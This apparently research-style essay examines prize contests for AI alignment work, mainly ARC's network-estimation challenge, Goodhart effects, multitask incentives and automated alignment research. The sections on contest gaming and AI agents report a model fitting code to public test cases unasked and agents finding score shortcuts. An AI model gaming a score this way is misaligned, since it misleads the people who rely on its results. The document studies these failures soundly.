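Entrants did produce real mathematics. At least four teams built the same collection of directions. A proof by kaileh57 shows that in an idealised, infinitely wide network, no fixed collection of the same size with non-negative weights on its members could have an error more than about 0.02% lower than theirs. jamesrahenry took the agreement between teams as a sign that the structure was there to be found. Andrei Bulzan, who reported using billions of tokens of AI output without personally editing any code, suggested instead that if most teams were consulting the same few AI models, the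 models might have led them to the same idea.

Purely mechanistic methods did worse than sampling-based ones. The entrant trim_qewas replaced the approximate averages and correlations in a mechanistic method with the true ones and calculated a score of 0.55, about fifth place on the leaderboard at the time. Tracking those two quantities more accurately could not improve on that score. The team Puffi submitted both kinds of method. Its best sampling-based entry scored 0.91, and its mechanistic entry scored 16.5, worse than plain sampling.

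But the mechanistic entry was closer to what ARC had asked for. On a set of 30 networks, its error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of a version of ARC's own method, and 48% lower than that of a more elaborate version that used about 200 times as much computation. Puffi would have gained nothing from writing the second program if the contest had been decided only by score.

The score served its purpose if ARC wanted to learn which methods best estimate these particular networks, and the result was partly a surprise. If ARC wanted better mechanistic methods, the score failed, because it led most contestants to work on other methods. ARC's evidence that mechanistic methods perform best came from wide networks, but the Phase 1 networks were narrow and deep. This is close to extremal Goodhart, because the link between accuracy and mechanistic analysis held in the cases ARC had studied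 but not outside them.

jamesrahenry measured where it breaks by comparing a mechanistic method with plain sampling on networks of five widths and seven depths. At a width of 64, sampling became the better method before 24 layers. At a width of 1,024, it did so only at 48 layers or more. For the shape used in Phase 1, the two were almost exactly level, so clever sampling had a good chance of winning.

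### Studying the meter and the test cases

The meter cannot measure computation that happens outside flopscope, so Phase 1 charged entrants for the time their programs spent outside it, at 100 billion operations per second. This charge was large enough that honest entrants had to study it. In one of Bulzan's runs, outside work took 0.17 seconds, less than 0.4% of the running time, but accounted for 12% of the computation charged.

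Contestants could also exploit the charge. If a program did 400 billion operations per second outside the meter, its author would be charged for only a quarter of them. ARC warned at launch that the meter was "definitely hackable" and told entrants that they were responsible for making sure their programs did not exploit it.

One entrant, mliston, found that for certain large calculations the meter counted the multiplications but not the additions, so the budget allowed roughly twice as many samples. The entrant used the error to reach eleventh place with a score of 0.86, then told the organisers, declared the entry invalid and did not choose it for the final evaluation. Another entrant had audited the standard operations and found nothing to exploit, because the audit had not covered calculations that large.

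Contestants also targeted the test cases. AIcrowd ran each submission on 100 networks, 50 that counted towards the public score and 50 that stayed hidden. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every hidden network but different amounts on the public ones, and thought this was very unlikely to be chance. jamesrahenry also wrote that a fair number of entrants worked only on the public 50, some apparently using hundreds of submissions to learn their peculiarities.

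Sometimes the AI fitted a program to the public test cases without being asked. According to jamesrahenry, an entrant called violeta documented GPT-5.5 doing this while it was improving violeta's program. A second AI model caught the problem when violeta had it check the work, and violeta then stopped the agents from testing on cases they had generated themselves. An entrant who hands the work to an AI agent is in the same position as ARC, because the agent tries to raise the score it can see, while the entrant cares about the score on networks that nobody has seen yet.

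A public score can mislead even if nobody tries to exploit it. Each team could make 50 submissions a day. Suppose a team tries 100 equally good versions of a program, and luck gives each public score a standard deviation of 5%. The best of the 100 will look about 12.5% better than it is, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Luck can have a large effect. The entrant ely2sh found that randomly rotating a fixed set of directions could change the error on a single network by a factor of three to five.

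The public networks also seem to have been easy. keenanpepper drew 20,000 random sets of 50 networks from the full collection, and only 0.19% were as easy as the public 50. The average error on new networks would therefore probably be higher than on the public board, even for entrants who had not fitted their programs to it.

### The entries that disappeared

For much of Phase 1, two entries led the public board with scores of about 0.001 and 0.015. The best valid score with a published method was 0.91, and nobody in the forum could explain how a legitimate program could do so much better. amalgonim tested several types of method and concluded that none could have produced those scores.

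AIcrowd recomputed the public board after the phase closed, and both leading entries were gone. One of the two entrants reappeared with an ordinary score of 1.34, and nearly all the other scores stayed the same. jamesrahenry concluded that the leaders had not found a missing technique. He also described the entries as "removed, not explained", which is the safer description. The removal shows that a public ranking can be badly wrong for weeks at the top, where most of the prize money is, but it does not show what those programs did.

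ednacob's entry then took first place with a score of 0.18, about five times better than the best score with a published method. Its error is lower than kaileh57's proof allows for any fixed set of 66,048 directions. If the entry is genuine, ednacob has found a way to adapt the sampling to each network, which several teams had shown to be possible in principle but could not do. ednacob had not published the method, which jamesrahenry called potentially "the single most valuable unpublished fact in the field".

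### What entrants kept to themselves

ARC set aside four fifths of the money in each phase for the three best scores, a total of $40,000 in Phase 1 and $80,000 in Phase 2. An entrant with a good idea had a reason to keep it secret, since rivals could copy it. That reason remained after Phase 1 closed, because Phase 2 used nearly the same task and had twice the prize money.

*A technique census of Phase 1* says that "score prizes reward silence". Its main evidence is that amalgonim found that 864 of 1,405 submissions had done better than amalgonim's own, nearly all of them without any public explanation. Of the 311 entrants on the public board, twenty published their findings. Even they held things back; jamesrahenry, for instance, left a sampling program out of a write-up during the competition.

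The figure of 864 counts submissions, not people, and one team could have made hundreds. Most people who enter any contest write nothing about it because writing takes time, and some entrants whose code came from an AI model may not have understood it well enough to explain. A fair test would need a similar contest without prizes for scores, and there is none. There is better evidence that the other prizes encouraged publication. ARC offered a separate prize for ideas, which greatly favoured entries with a written explanation, and AIcrowd offered up to $5,000 for contributions to the community. Fourteen new write-ups appeared between 14 and 18 August, around the deadline for submitting them.

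Contestants soon benefited from each other's published work. pranay212 combined other teams' published techniques and got the lowest raw error of any published method. keenanpepper released data on 500,000 random networks, which several rivals used. Publication also let people find mistakes. Puffi estimated that adding one more set of directions to the standard collection cut the error by 19%, but ely2sh put the gain at about 0.9%. Because both teams had described their work, someone could notice the disagreement and the teams could work out the reason for it.

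The silence hurt the other entrants more than it hurt ARC. Every submission is a program on AIcrowd's servers, and ARC can examine the ones competing for prizes. How much it can learn from them depends on how readable they are. When ARC launched the contest, it said it did not know if it could draw general lessons from programs written mostly by AI.

### How the organisers responded

To reduce the effect of luck and overfitting, ARC and AIcrowd decided the prizes on networks that nobody had seen. Each team could choose up to two submissions, which AIcrowd would run on new networks made from private random seeds. The organisers would use enough networks to tell close entries apart reliably. AIcrowd also cut the daily limit for Phase 2 from 50 submissions per team to 10.

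Scoring programs on fresh networks works well against regressional Goodhart and overfitting to the public cases. It does not prevent contestants from using low-compute arithmetic, which works on any network. To stop that, AIcrowd needed to change what programs could do.

For Phase 1, the organisers could only review what people had done. One participant asked, *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?*, meaning the share of a program's computation that the meter counted. AIcrowd's Sharada Mohanty replied that no single test could classify every program. The organisers would estimate case by case how much computation an entry had really done, and ARC's decision would be final. Finding or reporting a flaw in the meter would not disqualify anyone, but deliberately bypassing the meter could.

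Phase 2 banned all computation outside flopscope. Programs could still use Python to decide which calculations to request, and AIcrowd allowed 0.4 seconds for this, calling it "a plumbing allowance, not free compute". Automatic checks examine each submission, AI agents may examine anything suspicious, and a person reviews the cases that remain. ARC can also reject a data file that it considers to be computation in disguise. A program still computes the score, but people must decide which scores count. This takes much less work than judging every entry, because they need to look closely only at suspicious entries and those likely to win money.

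The meter still had problems in Phase 2, when a participant listed open reports of billing errors, numbered 264 to 278. Mohanty said the organisers planned to deal with some of the problems entrants had disclosed and re-score the affected submissions before teams chose their final entries. Entrants did not yet know what the rules would measure or how their programs would rank.

For Phase 2, the organisers also made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. The new budget of about 2.2 trillion operations allows roughly 65,000 plain samples, about as many as before. But according to jamesrahenry's measurements, networks that wide and shallow are well inside the range where mechanistic methods beat plain sampling. Mechanistic methods would still have to beat the much better sampling methods that entrants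 developed in Phase 1.

Choosing a network shape that suits ARC's preferred methods is a reasonable way to make the score a better proxy, but it is a little circular, because ARC already knew that mechanistic methods do well on wide, shallow networks. ARC would learn less from a win there than it would have from a win on the deep networks of Phase 1. The organisers thought 16 layers were still enough to make depth a real difficulty.

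The most direct remedy was the prize for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC awards it at its discretion to the method that most improves its understanding. ARC is less interested in methods that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or careful code optimisation, though much of what succeeded in Phase 1 was of this kind. The prize targets causal Goodhart, because a judge can ask how an entry got its score.

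The score still matters here too, because ARC said it would probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one whose new mechanistic ideas had improved performance most. Puffi's mechanistic program might deserve the prize by that standard, but a judge reading in order of score would reach it late.

### Why ARC could not simply require a mechanistic method

To get mechanistic methods, ARC could have disqualified all others, but nobody has a precise definition of "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to find a formal substitute for one.

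ARC's researchers wanted to ask for a method that does strictly better than random sampling, judged by its total error over every possible budget. The error of random sampling with *n* samples is *V*/*n*, so its total error is *V* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). This sum is about 7.5 × *V* after a thousand terms and 14.4 × *V* after a million, and it grows without limit. A slightly better method could have a finite sum. The researchers conjectured that a mechanistic method with a finite sum always exists. If so, they might have been able to find mechanistic methods by searching for ones that passed the test, which AI systems are good at.

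An internal OpenAI model, working with ARC, found a counterexample showing that methods that pass the test do not always exist, and ARC checked it in Lean. The test also admits the wrong methods, since quasi-Monte Carlo (sampling at evenly spread points) often passes it but is not mechanistic, as Hilton and colleagues note. skye_nygaard's method is of this kind. A contest that required entrants to pass the test would therefore have admitted the programs ARC was trying to move beyond.

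ARC still finds the test useful as a guide for AI systems, and many of the mechanistic methods ARC has discovered pass it. But ARC has to use its own judgment to decide who gets paid, because even its excellent mathematicians cannot write down exactly what it wants.

A participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November 2026. Mechanistic methods did not lead the public leaderboard in Phase 1. The organisers promised a report classifying the submitted methods, which should show whether the new networks in Phase 2 changed that.

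### Adding reviewers to a measurable rule

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, since larger models usually do better. Such tasks might show where training had gone wrong in ways that more computing power would not fix. Each entrant submitted a set of questions with answers. The organisers ran it on several families of models of increasing size, including some that entrants could not test themselves, and plotted the results.

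A downward slope made an entry eligible but did not determine what it would win. Reviewers also considered how strong and general the trend was, how much the task mattered and how surprising the result was. A trick question that confused large models could not win much if the reviewers thought it unimportant. Sam Bowman had contrasted this scheme with the AI Alignment Awards.

Over two rounds, the reviewers awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each, $55,000 in all, and no grand or second prizes. One winning task added a "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Small models scored near chance, but larger ones could answer the original question and gave that answer, as if the "not" weren't there. In another, the model had to say whether a bet had been a good decision after learning how it turned out. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one even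 for someone who wins, but larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its result.

The trends were real for the models of the time, but many did not last. Jason Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on models trained with about five times as much computation. They reported in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* that performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose. Their explanation was that these six tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model, so that small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the easier one, and large ones do the intended one. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on the task about bets.

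This is another case of the extremal type. The slope measured across one range of model sizes was a poor guide to what would happen at larger sizes, which mattered most to the people who cared about the prize. Checking could not have prevented this, because the larger models were not available. The reviewers could limit what the organisers paid for a trend of uncertain importance, which would not have been possible with a fixed payment for the steepest slope.

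The prize was still useful. The organisers, Ian McKenzie and colleagues, wrote in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (2023) that the tasks had helped people discover the U-shaped trends, and concluded that trends across model sizes were less reliable than they had thought. Other researchers could find these trends because the winning entries were public sets of questions. To win, entrants had to make public the weakness they had found in large models, whereas an entrant in ARC's contest could win a score prize without telling the other entrants how the program worked.

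## The pull toward subproblems that can be scored

A funder who cannot state a test of success for a large problem can instead offer a prize for a subproblem, a narrower question whose answers people can check. Even if nobody exploits the score and the best entry wins, the contest may draw people away from more important questions that nobody knows how to score.

### Rewarding one task out of two

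Economists call this a multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with an argument about paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly and teachers responded strongly to money.

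Suppose an employer can measure task 1 but cannot measure task 2 at all. The best reward for each unit of measured work is then

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more of each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement.

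C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the worker drops for each extra unit of task 1, so the top line is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The table sets B₁, C₁₁ and C₂₂ to 1 and assumes that luck plays no part, so the bottom line is 1.

| How the tasks affect each other | C₁₂ | Value of unmeasured work, B₂ | Best reward, α |
|---|---|---|---|
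| Independent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compete for effort | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compete for effort | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Compete for effort | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Make each other easier | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the fourth row, the employer would do best to penalise the measured work, even though it is useful. In the last row, a strong reward is right because doing more of the measured task makes the other one easier for the worker. Luck in the measurement weakens the case for a reward. If rσ² is 1, the figure in the second row falls from 0.5 to about 0.29.

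Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure how carefully the builder works. If the builder can move time freely between speed and care, and a job done without care is worthless, even a small bonus for punctuality makes the builder spend all the time on speed. The homeowner should therefore pay a fixed price.

A prize funder is worse placed than the homeowner in one way, because it pays no wage and is in no position to ask researchers to divide their time sensibly. An employer who pays a fixed wage can ask this of a worker, and in the model a worker with nothing to gain either way agrees. The formula also depends on the worker doing some of the unmeasured task without a reward. Many alignment researchers do, because they are worried about AI, and their time is the easiest for a badly chosen prize to misdirect.

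### How to spend ten days

Suppose a researcher divides ten days between a scored task, which gets *m* days, and an unscored task, which gets *u* days, and the value of the result is √(*m* × *u*). This formula describes two tasks that are useless without each other, such as building a test for deception and working out whether the test would mean anything for a more capable system. An even split gives a value of 5. If a prize leads the researcher to spend nine days on the scored task, the value falls to √9, or 3, and if the researcher spends all ten days on it, the value is zero.

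This depends on the value of each task being tied to work on the other. If they are separate problems and the total value is simply *m* + *u*, every split gives 10. The prize then does no harm, but it helps only if it makes people work longer or the scored task is worth more per day.

The result also changes if the prize attracts people who would otherwise have done neither task, such as a newcomer who spends ten days on the scored task.

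| What people do | Scored days | Unscored days | Value if both tasks are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Researcher switches, no newcomer | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Newcomer arrives, researcher does not switch | 15 | 5 | 8.7 |
| Newcomer arrives and researcher switches | 19 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Same, but newcomer gives one day to the unscored task | 18 | 2 | 6.0 |

The third row is the best case for a prize, and the fourth is worse than having no prize. If the researcher switches, newcomers must work 16 scored days to make up for the four unscored days lost. A funder should therefore care a great deal about who enters. A contest does the field little harm if it attracts programmers with no previous interest in alignment, but it could do a lot if it attracts a few dozen experienced alignment researchers.

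### Working where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth gives his account of how the field has already drifted towards easy problems without much help from prizes. He compares most researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

In Wentworth's main example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but Bob's results are easy to see and their effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. After many such cases, Wentworth argues, most of the field is working on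 whatever is easy.

Wentworth also thinks individuals avoid hard problems even before anyone rewards them for doing so. A third researcher, Carol, notices that an AI could make a failure undetectable by tampering with its sensors. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on the sensors, sees no way to start, and returns to an easier problem. She can then justify the change, for instance by calling her work a useful first step.

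Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, and none of them enters a contest. The multitask problem also arises outside prizes, since a funder who renews grants because of visible results is rewarding a measure too. Wentworth acknowledges that the story of Alice and Bob would be just as plausible if the easy problems were the right ones. The story explains how a field could drift, but it doesn't show that this field has drifted to the wrong problems, and Wentworth says his post doesn't aim to persuade people that it has.

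Many people who replied to Wentworth disagreed with him. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* accused him of comparing real research with an ideal that nobody has achieved. The commenter noted that language researchers had long dismissed neural networks for learning surface patterns without real understanding, yet the networks turned out to be a great advance. Wentworth answered that most work in any field is bad, and that he objected to the bad work being the most popular. The commenter replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI as well, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale. The two agreed that interpretability might be on the right track, though Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field seems to have.

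Another commenter argued that alignment researchers had lost about as much time by refusing to give up on hard problems. Theorists have listed different hard parts, so many of the lists must be wrong, and someone who sticks to a wrong list may spend years on an irrelevant question. With a score, that person could at least see that they were making no progress. One reader sympathised with the drunk, who might find his keys if they happen to be in the light. In the ten-day example, this means that a day on the unscored task may produce nothing.

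A later reviewer called the post mostly a complaint that other researchers' taste differs from Wentworth's, and thought much of what he objects to is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. A second reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

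### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to the same forum, gave a different reason for worrying about this kind of drift. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and expects that they won't release an AI system while a legible problem is obviously unsolved but may well release one that has problems they cannot see.

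If leaders delay deploying AI because of safety problems they understand, solving one of these legible problems removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time for work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for someone worried about catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because it gives leaders a new reason to wait.

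Several people doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, started calling itself MechaHitler. Dai replied that the argument still works if "legible" is replaced by "actually likely to delay a release". Another commenter worried less about false confidence than about direct damage, and thought that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The same person distrusted any argument that we shouldn't do something good because other people would react badly to it.

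Readers also asked for examples. Dai was reluctant to give any, because people who couldn't see a problem would dismiss it and then dismiss the argument too. One reader replied that legible problems might be the more important ones, in which case Dai would be sending scarce talent towards navel-gazing. Dai then published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes the difficulty of winning a race to build AI while taking proper care over safety. Dai ends the list with some doubt that anyone could make all the problems clear to the people who matter.

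The problems that leaders can see are not necessarily the ones a program can score. A program can easily score estimates of a random network's average output, but few executives would delay a product because the estimates were poor. Dai's argument therefore counts most against prizes for preventing embarrassing failures that companies already want to fix, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. It counts in favour of a prize for explaining a neglected danger clearly, though a panel would have to judge the entries.

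Dai also takes up Christiano's objection from an earlier debate that work on a visible problem may build the knowledge needed for a less visible one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this would make C₁₂ negative. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on. The disagreement is partly about facts, since someone could check how often past work on visible problems helped with less visible ones.

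### The case for measuring

Some researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, draw the opposite conclusion from all this arguing and think people should argue less and measure more. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper Hendrycks worked on, describes alignment theory as a discursive approach driven by intuition and says that it can mislead researchers. It gives equally plausible arguments for and against working on several areas of research. One argument for aligning AI with human preferences is that a system that takes its instructions literally may do something terrible. An argument against it is that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training AI to satisfy people mostly makes it more intelligent. Ren and colleagues think that neither argument settles anything and that someone should check what the alignment benchmarks measure.

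Another reason to think that metrics lead to progress is that a published score lets people improve something before anyone understands it, which is how much of engineering has worked. One reply to Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's point that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Another reply calls theoretical work on agents a castle in the clouds and argues that alignment became a serious subject only when people started experimenting on real models. A theorist answered that we can learn little from experiments on today's models about what a superintelligent system would do.

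Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They combined these into one number per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

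| Safety benchmark | What a good score indicates | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
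| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks are about as closely related to general ability as those tests are. Researchers have used QuALITY to study ways of supervising powerful AI. A larger model will usually score better on these four, and the company that trained it could present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The pattern is different for the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, and more capable models did worse on the last one.

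If a prize's score mostly reflects general ability, the funder pays for progress that would have happened anyway, and the contestant with the most computing power has a large advantage. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would have this problem, but a funder can check a benchmark before announcing a contest by running the same calculation on existing models.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence is accurate, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on one test of knowledge, while a different measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A model can improve its Brier score by knowing more, as well as by judging its own knowledge better. The score can still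 be useful for comparing two methods applied to the same model, since the model's knowledge then stays roughly the same. A contest could therefore use it if every entrant had to start from the same model.

A low correlation shows only that a higher score requires something other than general ability. Ren and colleagues point out that this doesn't make a benchmark good. A pointless test could have the same property. The figures also come from models from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since trained against several of these failures, so a funder would need to repeat the calculation on current models.

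### ARC's two subproblems

ARC has run contests on two subproblems from its own research. The networks in its White-Box Estimation Challenge have random weights, so they do nothing useful and their safety doesn't matter. One entrant said that trained networks would be much more motivating. ARC agrees that trained networks are the real target but calls random ones the first step. It says good methods for trained networks are hard to design even when the networks are tiny. It plans to find methods that work on random networks and then adapt them to follow each step of training.

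ARC thinks that a trained network keeps all the messiness of a random network and gains a lot of new structure. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour and then have to say that something complicated happens in the rest of the network, and a reader can't tell whether that part matters. If researchers already understood random networks well, they could start from there and keep track of the structure that training adds.

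When asked what this was based on, ARC mentioned a broader conjecture, roughly that methods which analyse a network's structure can always do as well as sampling. It said its evidence was mainly examples where the conjecture seems to hold, the lack of convincing counterexamples and more abstract reasoning. This is modest support for a research programme, and ARC presents it as a bet. The counterexample that ARC has since checked in Lean concerns a stricter requirement, that a method should do better than sampling, so it does not refute this conjecture. ARC also said that if good methods for random networks did not exist, it would rather find out soon and give up. A contest can help with that, because many people trying and failing would be some evidence that such methods do not exist.

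One commenter objected that the errors in a trained network may not look random. They expected the errors to contain structure that an adversary could exploit and that a good method would need to use. If so, a method that treated the errors as random noise might fail where it mattered most. Another commenter had built a model that took the weights of small trained networks as input and found text those networks had memorised. It was faster than sampling but slower than another existing method.

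ARC chose random networks partly because they made the contest harder to game, even though this moved the task further from its goal. If contestants knew what kind of trained networks to expect, they could use a lot of computing power before the deadline to fit a program that predicted the answers, and methods that analyse the network would struggle to compete. Funders who want scores they can trust will often have to choose between a task close to their goal and one that is harder to game.

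ARC's arrangement partly resembles one that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. In their model, an employer who can separate two tasks does better to give the easily measured work to one person, with a strong reward, and the rest to somebody else. ARC pays outsiders for better scores on random networks, while its own staff think about how to get from there to trained ones. Running the contest takes some of the staff's time, but the prize does not tempt them to drop the unscored work. The arrangement works only if somebody does get from random networks to trained ones, as in the ten-day example, where scored days are worth nothing without unscored ones. ARC also reserves some of the money for the idea that most improves its understanding, which gives entrants a reason to think about more than the score.

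The other subproblem was about matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two questions from ARC's research. The first was about tables with missing entries. Suppose a table lists the correlations among three quantities. The first and second have a correlation of 0.9, as do the second and third, but the entry for the first and third is missing. That entry must be between 0.62 and 1, because real data could not produce any other value. A table that real data could produce is called positive semidefinite.

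ARC asked whether an algorithm could tell, in time roughly proportional to *n* × *m*, if a table with *n* rows and *m* known entries could be completed in this way. For 10,000 rows and 100,000 known entries, that is about a billion steps, while standard methods for a full table take about a thousand times as many. ARC's second question was whether a similarly fast algorithm could find a suitable table when the known entries come from multiplying a matrix by its own transpose. Entrants could win with an algorithm or with a proof that the task was as hard as a problem experts already believed to be hard.

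This criterion was close to ideal because any competent mathematician could check a solution and nobody could win by impressing the judges. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* reports useful submissions but no complete solution. ARC gave three partial prizes of $500 each, including one to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper. ARC mainly concluded that the questions were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple answer.

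Part of the trouble was what ARC had asked for. An algorithm of this kind allows a small error ε, and ARC wanted a running time that grew only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If ε is one in a million, that logarithm is about 20, while 1/ε itself is a million. ARC came to think that only the slower kind of algorithm, whose running time grows with 1/ε, was possible. An update to the forum copy of *Prizes for matrix completion problems* said that the first question probably had no solution in the form ARC wanted and advised people not to start work on it. In January 2024, after the contest had closed, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) solved the slower version.

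ARC later called the matrix prize "less central" to its work. Perhaps the questions never mattered much, or perhaps they mattered until ARC's research changed direction. The contest rewarded what it said it would, but the answers would still have been less useful to ARC in 2026 than in 2023. The three partial prizes cost only $1,500, but ARC did not pay the people who tried and failed for their time. Other researchers learned from these attempts that an obvious approach was difficult, which is more than they usually learn from a failure. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that alignment researchers rarely write up their failures and that people waste effort repeating them.

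### When AI agents can raise a score

Until recently, a scored contest was mainly a way to get more people to work on a problem. AI agents can now do much of this work, and two 2026 experiments show how well.

In the first example, Wen and colleagues scored their agents on how much of the performance gap was recovered when a strong model learned from a weaker one. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which started from slightly different hints and shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

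The methods did less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics problems the agents had not worked on and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement, although it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Some agents also found shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak one. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

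The second experiment did more to check that better scores meant better behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model and tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark secret. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This rule excluded only methods that reduced ability, so an agent could still have raised the safety scores by making the model more capable,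 as Ren and colleagues warned. But every method for a given failure started from the same small model, so no agent could get better scores simply by using a larger one.

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. For two tasks, the geometric mean is √(*m* × *u*), the same expression as in the ten-day example. Chen and colleagues thus stopped the agents from neglecting any benchmark, but this scoring rule works only for things that somebody has managed to measure.

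For all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. A selected method for each failure also mostly beat the untrained model when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and it still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A contest that ranks entries by a single score is therefore more likely to reward improvements that do not carry over than one that combines several scores.

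Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that people had attempted, and took 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods while the humans could not, and because the best result of about 150 attempts was partly due to luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

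Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them, but the two experiments gave different results on whether variety helps. Anthropic found that agents without different starting hints soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Chen and colleagues found no link between the range of ideas the agents explored and the agents' scores, and on flattery 98% of the agents' proposals used the same basic method. If variety does help, there is still a reason to hold a contest, because human entrants may think of things that many copies of one model would not.

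In the ten-day example, suppose that AI agents supply 90 days of scored work at almost no cost. Without the agents, an even split was best. With them, a researcher who splits the ten days evenly produces √(95 × 5), or about 22, while one who spends all ten on the unscored task produces √(90 × 10), or 30. A prize that persuades people to do scored work therefore does more harm than it did before, and a funder who wants only a better score can probably get it more cheaply by running agents.

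This assumes that humans are better at the unscored work and that it is worth doing. Anthropic suggests that the scored work might help with the rest, because a good enough way of training strong models with weak supervision could also be used to train AI systems to judge fuzzier research. That would make C₁₂ negative, as Christiano and ARC hope it is in their own cases. The poor transfer to coding and to a production model is a reason for caution, but one experiment with one simple score doesn't settle the question. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this by training agents on various scored proxies, then giving them finished research projects published too late to be in their training data and seeing which training helps most.

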